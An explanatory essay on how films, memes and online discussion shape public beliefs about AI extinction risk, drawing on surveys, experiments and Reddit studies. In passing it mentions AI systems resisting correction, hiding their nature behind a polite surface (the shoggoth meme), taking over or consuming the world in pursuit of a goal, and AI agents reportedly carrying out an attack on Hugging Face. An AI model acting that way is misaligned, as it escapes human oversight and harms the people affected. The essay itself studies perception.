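Cultivation theory is the idea that repeated exposure to stories shapes what people believe about the real world. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed it to explain the effects of television. For example, crime dramas contain far more violence than most viewers' lives, so he expected people who watch a lot of television to overestimate their own chance of becoming victims. On this theory, people can come to believe that AI is dangerous by seeing dangerous machines in many films, even if no single film convinces them.

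A correlation between viewing and fear wouldn't prove that viewing causes fear. People who already worry about technology may choose to watch films about it. Something else may also cause both the viewing and the fear. For instance, people in dangerous neighbourhoods may stay in and watch more television, and they have good reason to fear crime whatever they watch.

Interviewing the same people twice removes some of these problems. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 and used a regression of the form

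support in autumn = a + b₁ × support in spring + b₂ × science fiction viewing + … + error.

Here b₂ measures whether people who watched more science fiction changed their views differently from people who started with the same level of support but watched less. The estimate was 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. People who watched science fiction nearly every day were three steps above those who watched it least on the viewing scale, so the estimated difference between them was only 0.06 points, in the direction of more support. The 95% range runs from about −0.12 to +0.24, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Overall television viewing, which is closer to what Gerbner had in mind, made no detectable difference either.

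Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, regular viewers of science fiction were more supportive of AI than people who didn't watch it (2.89 compared with 2.30). But among regular science fiction viewers, those who regularly talked about technology were far less supportive than those who never did (1.77 compared with 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, made science fiction's menacing machines look exaggerated, while conversations may have focused on them, but these explanations are speculative. Adding the combinations to the model also raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

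Any comparison of heavy and light viewers can underestimate the effect of films, because almost everyone knows what the Terminator is. If films have shaped the whole culture, people who rarely watch them will have picked up the same ideas from friends and newspapers, and the two groups will look alike.

Comparing countries with different stories might avoid this problem. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western fiction with the friendlier ones common in Japan, such as Doraemon, a robot cat. If stories create fear, Japanese audiences should be less afraid of AI. But Japan differs from Western countries in many other ways, and its writers may create friendly robots because people there already like robots. The full report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, drew its findings from discussions and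 focused on Britain. It is more useful for learning what the stories contain than for measuring their effects.

### What happens when researchers remind people of the films?

People choose which films they watch, but an experiment avoids this problem because the researchers choose who is reminded of the films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. They also summarised it for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before the ones about weapons, and half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the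 weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if the film questions came first, but this was true only of the most dedicated fans. The effect of question order on fans is better evidence than the link with viewing, because the researchers controlled the order. But a result found in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one found in the whole sample.

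Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained in their own words why they feared the weapons. In a blog post about the same research, Carpenter argued that campaigners against the weapons were drawing on a concern the public already had. That seems right for weapons, since people don't need a film to fear a machine built to kill. But films could have more influence on opinion about AI in general, where the danger is less obvious.

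*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the 1,936 people in the March 2020 survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. People were randomly assigned to also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. The pictures shown with the text also varied at random. One group saw a Terminator robot, Skynet's logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Others saw voice assistants, friendly-looking robots or no pictures.

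The pictures made no significant difference to support for AI by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the film villains with the warning to 2.70 among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful text. The combined effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in support. Seeing a picture for a few seconds is also very different from watching films for years, so the experiment can't rule out a slow effect of the kind Gerbner described.

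### What people picture when they think of AI

Films may have shaped people's idea of what AI is more than their opinion of it. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in Britain through an online panel and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots and 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions. The researchers thought it was understandable to confuse AI with robots, partly because films so often give AI a body, but they worried that this would make people think about killer robots instead of biased software. It could also distract people from the possibility of a dangerous AI without a body.

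A fear of robots doesn't have to come from films. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) describes a British survey in which people were more scared of AI in household devices and driverless cars than of AI that helps with policing or medical diagnosis. People can know that a driverless car could run them over without having seen it in a film.

People rarely mention films when they describe AI. Only 14 of the 622 British respondents did, and two of them named *The Terminator*. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI, a larger share, 11%, mentioned fiction, and 35 of the 1,936 respondents named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Those who brought up science fiction were no less supportive of AI than other respondents. Only about 1% of all respondents mentioned both science fiction and a danger from AI, but many answers were just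 a word or two, which left little room for both.

The British survey also asked about the idea that AI might "enable computers to become more powerful than us". 44% had heard of it, 45% were concerned about it and 30% thought it likely to come true. More men than women had heard of it (48% and 39%). Cave and colleagues thought this might be because writers have mostly aimed science fiction at boys. If they are right, and such stories create fear, men should be more afraid than women. But in YouGov's American survey of spring 2026, men and women were equally concerned about AI ending the human race.

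Better-off people were also more likely to have heard of the idea. This surprised the researchers, because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless news about AI with pictures of the Terminator. The researchers did not ask people where they had got their ideas, and recommended that someone study this.

Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. About 46% said they got information about AI from entertainment, and these people were no more likely than the rest to think that AI could take over the world. Respondents could tick any number of things that AI can do, and 228 ticked "take over the world" but only 87 ticked "feel emotion". So at least 141 of the 228, or 62%, ticked "take over the world" without ticking "feel emotion". These people probably weren't imagining a machine that hates humans.

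The survey did find a link between fear and believing what films show. People who thought that entertainment portrays AI realistically were 1.3 times more likely to believe it could take over the world, with a reported P value of 0.005. The published counts show that 108 of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic (24%) believed this, compared with 33 of the 175 who found them unrealistic (19%). The 1.3 is a ratio of odds:

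(108 / 347) / (33 / 142) = 1.34.

This is weaker evidence than the P value makes it look. With groups of this size, a gap of five points or more would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The reported P value may come from a test that also included people who had no view on whether the portrayals were realistic. Even if the link is real, cause and effect could be reversed, since people who already expect AI to take over will naturally find films about it more realistic.

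People who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI. Among respondents who were either optimistic or pessimistic, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people fear AI because they believe what they see in films. Entertainment also includes many friendly machines, and more respondents associated AI on screen with helpful robots (647) than with killer robots (527).

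### Do films make the risk easier to dismiss?

Many people think the best-known stories about dangerous AI are unrealistic. The table shows how respondents in the same survey rated the portrayal of AI in several titles.

| Title | Realistic | Unrealistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Black Mirror* | 56.9% | 28.5% |
| *I, Robot* | 51.0% | 28.7% |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 43.8% | 34.7% |
| *Terminator* films | 35.1% | 48.5% |
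| *The Matrix* | 29.3% | 51.3% |

*Source: Nader and colleagues. The remaining respondents were not sure.*

In the film of *I, Robot*, a computer takes control of people because it concludes this is the best way to protect them. That is closer to the researchers' account than Skynet's war on humanity, and far more people found it realistic. Nader and colleagues explain the ratings differently. They suggest that people find a portrayal more believable when it shows both good and bad sides of AI.

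The second claim is true only if people also conclude from an unrealistic film that the risk itself is unreal. The focus-group participant who expected an accident rather than a robot war rejected the film's version but was still worried. Very few of the people who disagreed with the Statement on AI Risk told Rethink Priorities that the fear was science fiction. Films may have influenced some people who don't realise it or don't want to say so, but there is no sign that many consciously reject the risk for this reason.

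The closest thing to an experimental test is the study by Bingaman and colleagues that used pictures of film villains. People who saw the villains with the warning were less favourable to AI than those who saw the warning with other pictures or none, which is the opposite of what you would expect if a reminder of the Terminator made people discount the warning. The group that saw the villains averaged 2.22. The average for everyone who read only the warning was 2.41, so the groups that didn't see the villains must have averaged about 2.5. Picking out the lowest of 16 groups after the fact exaggerates the difference. The study also asked about support for AI, not about the chance of extinction, and a person could dislike AI more after seeing the Terminator but take the end of humanity less seriously.

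Comparisons with fiction can also help opponents of a technology make their case. In 2020 the New York police acquired robot dogs, which reminded many residents of an episode of *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. City Council members pointed out the resemblance when they criticised the police's decision, and the contract ended the following April. Fiction was surely not the only reason, but the comparison didn't stop people from objecting. Carpenter noticed in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that when specialists argue about weapons policy, the silliness of science fiction comparisons could calm a heated debate. The effect of such a comparison might therefore depend on the audience.

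Researchers could test whether films stop people taking the risk seriously by giving one group a warning about extinction and another group the same warning with a picture of the Terminator, then asking both how likely extinction is and how much governments should do about it. A third group could read that the danger doesn't depend on AI being conscious or hating anyone. If people dismiss the risk mainly because they reject the film plot, that explanation should make them take it more seriously. Bode et al. (2024) wrote in *Cross cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers knew relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public at all.

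The main studies also predate ChatGPT. Films may influence opinion less now that most people have used real AI, or more, because an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face can remind people of a plot they once thought absurd.

Documentaries might have a different effect from fiction because they are presented as fact. Brewer and colleagues found no significant link between learning about technology from documentaries and support for AI, but that was in 2020, and the study covered documentaries on any kind of technology. A survey of people leaving a screening of a film such as *The AI Doc* would have the same weakness as the survey at Nate Soares's Harvard talk. A better study would randomly assign people to watch the documentary or something else.

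## What do jokes and memes do to the way people take the risk?

Nobody seems to have measured whether memes about AI change how seriously people take the risk of extinction. Experiments on other subjects suggest that humour makes people less likely to argue with a message, but also less likely to let it change their minds, and that it can make a problem seem less important. But memes have also introduced some researchers' ideas to people who would never have read a paper about them.

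The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for anything that spreads through a culture by imitation, such as a tune or a catchphrase. Online, the word usually means a picture, phrase or type of joke that people copy and alter. Several of the best-known memes about AI have kept their form while their meaning changed.

### Where the best-known memes came from

The most familiar jokes about an AI takeover come from films and television. People mention Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, when they see news of an impressive robot or a military AI system. The phrase "robot overlords" goes back to a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*, in which a newsreader thinks giant ants are about to conquer the Earth and hurries to welcome "our new insect overlords". When the quiz champion Ken Jennings lost to IBM's computer Watson on *Jeopardy!* in 2011, he wrote under his last answer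 that he welcomed "our new computer overlords". The original joke was about the newsreader's cowardice, but people now use the phrase for almost any machine that outdoes them.

In 2003 Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To do so, it turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. He chose a silly goal to show that an AI wouldn't need to hate anyone to be deadly. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. Critics of big business now use "paperclip maximizer" for companies that pursue profit regardless of the harm, and some people cite the example as proof that worrying about AI is ridiculous.

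Roko's basilisk comes from a 2010 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. A user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it, because the threat would give them a reason to help. Reading the argument would then put you in danger, so it was named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance. A common objection is that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for not having helped. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, which made it famous. It began as a puzzle in decision theory, but outsiders now mostly bring it up to make fun of people who worry about AI. The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't depend on it.

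A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. In December 2022 a Twitter user drew one wearing a smiley-face mask to represent a language model. The monster stands for what a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and the mask for the later training that makes it polite. The drawing makes the serious point that a friendly manner may reveal little about the system behind it, though people also share it just to say that AI is strange. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) criticises the comparison as a way to demean the models, and attributes it mainly to groups who feel threatened by the technology. That may be true of some people who share the drawing, but it has also been popular with people who build the models.

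P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a LessWrong comment in 2009. Until 2023, it was shorthand among people who already followed the subject. Then prominent researchers began to warn the public, and journalists started asking for their estimates. In 2024, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

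These numbers are hard to compare. Yoshua Bengio gave about 20% in 2023, which he based partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade. If all of his 20% came from that scenario, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe given human-level AI within a decade would be

0.20 / 0.50 = 40%.

In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving gave an estimate of 50%, conditional on someone creating superintelligence. The two men may therefore disagree much less than it seems from their estimates of 20% and 50%. "Doom" is also vague. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover.

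"Doomer" was a word for pessimists about oil supplies and the climate before people applied it to AI. Its opposite is "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. The name is a play on effective altruism, whose followers have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Supporters of e/acc added the label to their profile names, and some called their opponents doomers. A few of those opponents have adopted the insult. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*, called himself an "AI DOOMER" when he advertised one episode.

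### Disliking AI without fearing extinction

People use two other popular words to express contempt for AI without making any claim about extinction. "Clanker" is what soldiers in *Star Wars* call enemy robots, and by 2025 people were using it as a mock slur for real robots and chatbots. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces "slop" to words for dung and slime from around 1400. By about 2010, users of the forum 4chan were applying it to films and other culture they considered lazy, and it later came to mean poor AI-generated content. Cambridge Dictionary added that meaning in June 2025.

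Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned "AI slop" to find out what users meant by it. People complained about distorted bodies, nonsensical plots and videos of cruelty to animals, though some found slop entertaining. These complaints are about what AI produces now. People who see a lot of slop might conclude that AI is too incompetent to threaten anyone, so dislike of AI could even make the extinction risk seem less plausible.

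### Explaining, belonging and ending a discussion

A meme can convey an idea quickly, but only to people who have had the meme explained to them. "Paperclip maximizer" stands for the idea that a system could do enormous harm in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal. The shoggoth, a tentacled monster in a smiley-face mask, stands for the idea that a language model's good behaviour may be superficial. A newcomer who sees the shoggoth without an explanation learns nothing about how companies train language models.

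Because memes need this background, people can also use them to show which group they belong to. Some critics of P(doom) think it mainly signals that the speaker is one of the people who have thought seriously about AI risk, and they worry that it puts off everyone else. Programmers use jokes in a similar way. In *On Jokes and Boundaries*, Dorofeeva and Lammar (2025) studied 60 AI memes from a programming humour site and found that many set skilled coders apart from "vibe coders", who get a chatbot to write their code.

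A label can also end a discussion. If someone explains why an AI system might resist correction and someone else replies "OK, doomer", the subject changes from the argument to the person who made it. Replying "Skynet" can do the same by suggesting that the argument came from a film. It is hard to tell from the words alone whether such a reply is friendly teasing or an attempt to silence someone, because that depends on who is talking.

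Labels for people and labels for machines seem to go with different kinds of hostility. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify toxic posts in Reddit communities and their targets. In communities that support AI, 67.2% of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose it. In a community named after "clankers", 84.1% attacked AI systems. The study covered only text, so it would have missed anything in a picture, and much of the conflict it examined is about AI art and training data rather than extinction.

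### Message discounting

When an argument that people dislike comes as a joke, they can decide that the speaker wasn't serious and keep their own opinion, which is easier than looking for flaws in the argument. Psychologists call this message discounting.

Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne tested this in two studies published in 2007. In the first, 212 students read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the monologue funnier liked Maher more, followed what he said more closely and argued with it less in their heads, but they were also more likely to discount it. These correlations could partly reflect the students' politics, since those who already agreed with Maher probably found him funnier and had less to argue with.

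The second study was a better test because the researchers controlled how funny the message was. They wrote four versions of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy, which were more or less funny and either named him as the source or didn't. The 204 students who took part thought about the funny and serious versions in similar depth, but they discounted the funny ones more. Humour made the message no more persuasive in the short run. If about 102 students read each kind, the margin of error on the difference was

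1.96 × √(2 / 102) = 0.27

standard deviations, so the study could have missed a small effect.

A week later, however, the comedy had become more persuasive. Psychologists call this delayed increase a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember a message for longer than they remember their reason for dismissing it. Someone who laughs off the paperclip maximizer today might therefore find the idea more reasonable next month, having forgotten that it came from a joke. But someone who keeps seeing paperclip jokes is reminded each time that people joke about the subject, which could prevent the effect.

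### Humour about climate change and other serious subjects

Humour has sometimes made people take a risk more seriously. Nautilus' *A Scientist Walks Into a Bar* describes an experiment with a satirical video whose speaker claims climate change is a hoax and complains about how much work it takes to keep every scientist in on it. Climate sceptics who watched the video were later more likely to believe in climate change and thought it riskier. The effect was strongest among the most sceptical, who also had the most room to change their minds. Nautilus doesn't report how large the effect was.

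Viewers only get this joke if they see how hard such a hoax would be to organise, so the joke contains an argument. A joke about robot overlords gives no reason to think AI is dangerous, so it may not have the same effect. The paperclip maximizer is closer to the climate video, since people have to understand part of the researchers' case to get the joke.

Experiments on public service announcements are less encouraging. People thought a social problem less important to solve after seeing a funny announcement about it than after seeing a serious one. In a second study, with a sexual health non-profit, a funny message led fewer people to look for health information than a serious one did. These results are about priorities and behaviour, which a joke could affect without changing anyone's beliefs. If AI memes work the same way, they might help explain why some voters who think extinction likely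 still rank AI low as a priority, but no one has tested this.

Humour also affects what people think of the messenger. Physics Today's *Humor helps convey science, study suggests* (2025) describes an experiment in October 2020 in which more than 2,000 Americans saw a mock tweet from a fictional scientist, with a cartoon about how hard it is to design AI systems that allow for human behaviour and error. Different versions used satire, gave non-human things human traits, did both, or weren't funny. The study asked people about the scientist and whether the tweet was a legitimate source of information, but not whether AI is dangerous. Humour was linked to a better opinion of the scientist. In a 2026 study, however, it made people think worse of government science organisations that used it on social media.

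Jokes about the person giving the warning have a different effect. ScienceBlog's *Study reveals satire more damaging than direct criticism* describes seven studies, including experiments with 3,571 participants, in which satire gave people a worse impression of its target than direct criticism did. The researchers think this is because satire turns its target into a caricature. Mocking somebody as a doomer could therefore hurt their reputation more than a reasoned reply would, and may make people less willing to listen to their warnings. But the studies were about opinions of people, and someone can think a researcher is ridiculous and still worry about AI.

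### Why these results may not apply to AI memes

The students in the 2007 studies read a whole comic monologue or message, which was long enough to make an argument, while a meme may be one picture and six words. Many of the students also knew they were reading a famous comedian. People often don't know who made a meme, or whether that person was worried about AI, mocking people who worry, or just bored, so it is harder to predict what they would discount.

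People also see memes many times, often from friends, while participants in an experiment usually see a message once, because a researcher asked them to. Most people have heard serious discussion of climate change, so a joke about it adds to what they already know. But a joke may be the first thing some people hear about extinction from AI. It could make them curious, or lead them to dismiss the subject before they hear the argument that the risk is real.

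### What studies of AI memes have measured

Recent studies of AI memes describe what the memes contain and how people use them, but none measures their effect on opinion. *Memes About AI as Sociotechnical Narratives* examined 560 memes posted on the website Imgflip between 2016 and 2025. The four main categories were AI takeover, generative AI, art and AI's effects on society. Most memes repeated familiar ideas about AI instead of challenging them, and the study concluded that humour tends to flatten disagreement rather than intensify it. That conclusion is an interpretation of the memes, and people who saw them may have reacted differently.

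The programming memes that Dorofeeva and Lammar studied were about the quality of AI-written code and whether AI would replace programmers. They chose 60 memes about the value of coding work from a collection of 401, so the sample can't show how often programmers joke about extinction. Li and Banks studied what people wrote about slop but didn't test whether the word "slop" changed anyone's view of AI. The closest thing to an experiment is still the 2020 study by Bingaman and colleagues, which used pictures of film villains and asked about support for AI, not about extinction.

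### Have memes trivialised the risk or spread the word?

The argument that memes trivialise the risk relies mainly on the research on discounting and public service announcements. People who know the subject through jokes about overlords and basilisks may find it odd to ask a politician about it. Jokes about Skynet may also spread the film version of the danger, which is easier to reject than the version researchers describe.

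The case for memes is that they reach people whom books and papers don't. A player of *Universal Paperclips* can spend hours acting out Bostrom's argument without having heard of him. Far more people named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction in 2026 than in late 2022, and the shoggoth and P(doom) became widely known over the same period. That increase would be surprising if jokes had made most people stop thinking about the danger. But ChatGPT, news coverage and real incidents could explain it on their own, and it might have been larger without the jokes.

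The jokes that spread most easily are probably the least informative. Anyone can understand a remark about robot overlords, but it leaves out why an AI system might be dangerous. The shoggoth meme is more informative about AI for people who know how companies train models, who are also the least likely to need it. The paperclip maximizer may be the best compromise, because it takes only a sentence or two to explain.

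Researchers could find out by spending several weeks showing randomly chosen groups of people either memes about AI risk, a serious explanation of the same ideas or something unrelated. They would need to ask both how likely people think extinction is and where they rank it among other problems, since humour could affect the two answers differently. They should ask again after the memes stop, in case the jokes become more persuasive once people have forgotten where the ideas came from.

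## What do people say in online forums when the risk comes up?

People who discuss AI online mostly write about what it can do, whether it works, and whose job or art it threatens. No large study seems to have measured how they respond to warnings of extinction. On Reddit, abuse is rare in general AI communities but common in those where people go to argue for or against AI. Academics also make many of the objections that come up online, such as that the warnings are marketing or that chatbots only predict text, and some of these objections are strong.

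### What studies of comments have measured

*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 33,912 Reddit comments posted between the launch of ChatGPT and June 8, 2023. That period ended nine days after the Center for AI Safety released the Statement on AI Risk. A program sorted the comments into 232 topics by the words they used. The largest topic, with 1,488 comments (4.4%), was whether AI is conscious or intelligent, and the next nine included games, art, AGI and job automation. None of these ten topics was about extinction or losing control of AI, but they covered only 29% of the comments, so a smaller topic could have been about either.

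Tweets about ChatGPT in the same months were largely neutral to positive in tone, according to *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023). The most popular topics included education, search engines and cybersecurity. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) tracked the average sentiment of people who tweeted about AI over a longer period. Sentiment jumped at the end of 2021 and again in early 2023, mainly because of tweets about cryptocurrency. It showed no significant long-term trend on other topics.

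*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify 230,576 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025. Of these posts, 31% expressed trust in AI, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither. The study sorted distrust into seven grounds, and a post could give several. About 88% of the distrustful posts complained that AI was unreliable, while 16% suggested that it had harmful intentions, the least common ground. None of the seven covers the danger that researchers describe, in which an AI system causes a disaster without meaning any harm.

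The largest and most recent of these studies is by Zhang and colleagues, who collected 931,640 Reddit posts up to June 15, 2026. They counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. After removing very short, deleted and duplicate posts, they found that 30.0% of posts were toxic in 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, but only 4.4% in four general AI communities. A language model labelled the posts. In a sample that people had also labelled, it found 79% of the posts people had labelled toxic, and people agreed with 73% of its toxic labels.

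In the general communities, 67.5% of the toxic posts attacked AI systems or companies. The share of all posts that were toxic about anyone or anything else was therefore

4.4% × 32.5% = 1.4%.

Even if all of these posts had attacked people for warning about extinction, which is very unlikely, they would make up only about one in 70 posts. But the study didn't cover comments, which could be nastier. It also left out posts that users or moderators had removed, which probably included some of the worst abuse. And a joke at a researcher's expense may not be rude enough to count as toxic.

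The 30.0% is also weak evidence of how people discuss extinction, because only 1,467 of the 64,776 posts from the more argumentative communities came from AIDangers, and many of the others came from communities whose names referred to art, "slop" or being for or against AI. The number of posts in these communities rose by 141% around March 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator and people argued about pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, but the toxic share stayed between 28% and 32%. The study ended before the Hugging Face hack, so reactions to the 2026 warnings could have been different.

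*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that YouTube videos on controversial subjects, such as AI art and unregulated technology, attracted many comments. Videos about speculative futures tended to attract viewers who already knew a lot about AI. The published figures are counts of views, likes and comments, so they don't show what the comments said. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) acknowledges that researchers can't reliably tell which Reddit posts people wrote with AI.

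### What sentiment scores can't tell apart

A sentiment score measures whether the words in a comment are positive or negative, but not what the writer is positive or negative about. The table gives six invented replies to a news story about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, with the label a program would probably give each.

| Invented reply | What it expresses | Probable label |
| --- | --- | --- |
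| "Will this delay the next Claude?" | Indifference | Neutral |
| "Great news, my toaster has been waiting years for this" | Ridicule | Positive |
| "Nobody has shown how a chatbot would get from writing text to killing people" | Reasoned disagreement | Negative |
| "These doomers are a cult" | Hostility to people who warn | Negative |
| "They want you scared so you'll buy it" | Hostility to AI companies | Negative |
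| "This is terrifying and somebody has to stop them" | Fear of the risk | Negative |

Four of the replies would count as negative, including one from someone who takes the warning completely seriously. A rise in negative comments after a warning could therefore mean that people were alarmed or scornful.

Qi and colleagues quote a commenter who wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was "just tossing around words in an organized manner" and that AI was "just another marketing buzzword". They give this as an example of a negative comment that shows a lack of trust in AI. Someone with this view would probably dismiss a warning about extinction, but a comment from someone terrified of GPT-4's successors would also be negative.

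Zhang and colleagues' categories for toxic posts also don't separate attacks on people worried about extinction from attacks on other critics of AI. One category covers attacks on people who oppose, boycott, restrict or criticise AI, so it would include insults to an illustrator who hates image generators as well as insults to a researcher who wants to pause development. In one post they quote, the writer calls opponents "clueless fools" for not realising how much manual control goes into AI pictures, which is unrelated to extinction.

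These reactions don't all mean that people reject the danger. Someone can joke about it and still be worried, and anger at AI companies often comes from people who think the companies are being reckless. Indifference is the hardest to measure, because people who don't care mostly don't comment. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, wrote that online debate about the risk had begun to "turn tribal", with people calling each other names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", but didn't measure how often this happens. To find out, researchers could collect the comments under many stories about the same warning and record whether each commenter thinks the danger is real, and who or what the commenter is attacking.

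### "It's just marketing"

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and turns them into warnings. On this view, people who warn that AI could kill everyone are also advertising it, because they are telling investors and customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

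A related charge is that big companies use the fear to get rules that only they can afford to follow. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) cites a newspaper headline from October of that year, "Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger". The founder, Andrew Ng, argued that large companies wanted regulation that would hold back competitors who give their models away.

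In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these companies' leaders (45% had none at all and 29% had not so much), while 21% had some and 3% had a lot. People with so little trust are unlikely to take an AI executive's warning at face value. But distrust can also make the danger seem more real, because the same executives promise to keep AI safe. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% and 73% add up to 147%, at least 47% of Americans must be in both groups.

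Suspicion of the companies' motives is a reason to give their warnings less weight, but not a reason to think the danger is unreal. By Bayes' rule, a warning should change a listener's odds that the danger is real as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't).

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that companies would warn with 90% probability if it were real and 60% if it weren't. The fraction, 90% over 60%, is 1.5, so a warning raises the chance to about 14%. If companies would be equally likely to warn either way, the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. The chance would fall only if companies were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real than when it was.

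In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the Statement on AI Risk, so a sceptic who discounts AI companies' warnings still has to consider theirs. They add that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk, so they aren't neutral either.

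The events of 2026 make it harder to explain all talk of the risk as marketing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI admitted responsibility, although a sceptic could say that the hack flattered OpenAI by making its agents look formidable. Coxon had left Anthropic, so he was no longer paid to promote it. Amodei's call for slower development fits the marketing theory better, because the head of a leading company could gain from a slowdown that also applied to its rivals, though a company can believe a warning and also profit from it.

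Companies can have an interest in scepticism too. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that businesses could use doubts about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as the tobacco industry had done with doubts about the harm from smoking. He thought most scepticism up to then was honest intellectual debate, but that corporations would have a strong profit motive to politicise it and would probably succeed because the subject is so uncertain. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects objections that a company might find useful, such as that fear of AI leads to regulation, which stifles innovation. People can also hold that view sincerely, so Baum's argument is not a reason to reject sceptics' claims, just as Vinsel's is not a reason to reject the warnings.

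### "It distracts from the harm AI does now"

People who make this objection can accept some risk of extinction and still argue that biased software, surveillance and misinformation are already hurting people, and that society has limited attention to give to AI. One expert in Field's survey wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

Swoboda and colleagues divide the usual argument that talk of existential risk is a distraction into two steps. First, such talk increases investment and hype, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and helps companies and politicians steer attention towards the future. Second, these effects take attention away from present harms. They find little evidence for either step. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one on catastrophic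 risks from the largest models.

News coverage doesn't fit the objection well either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to categorize the risks mentioned in news articles about AI, and existential risk made up only 3.5% of the total. The share was probably higher in September 2026, when the warnings were in the headlines. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found no clear sign that headlines about extinction make people worry less about present harms.

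These results are about the public and the press, so they don't settle whether governments and research funders have neglected present harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want to spend money on cleaning up training data, while someone worried about superintelligence might think this would do nothing to prevent extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also rely partly on an analysis from the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users already take the risk seriously.

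### "It only predicts text"

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. According to this objection, a model that writes that it wants to survive is imitating what people have written and doesn't want anything. One expert told Field that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". If that is right, warnings about an AI system's goals are based on a misunderstanding of how the technology works.

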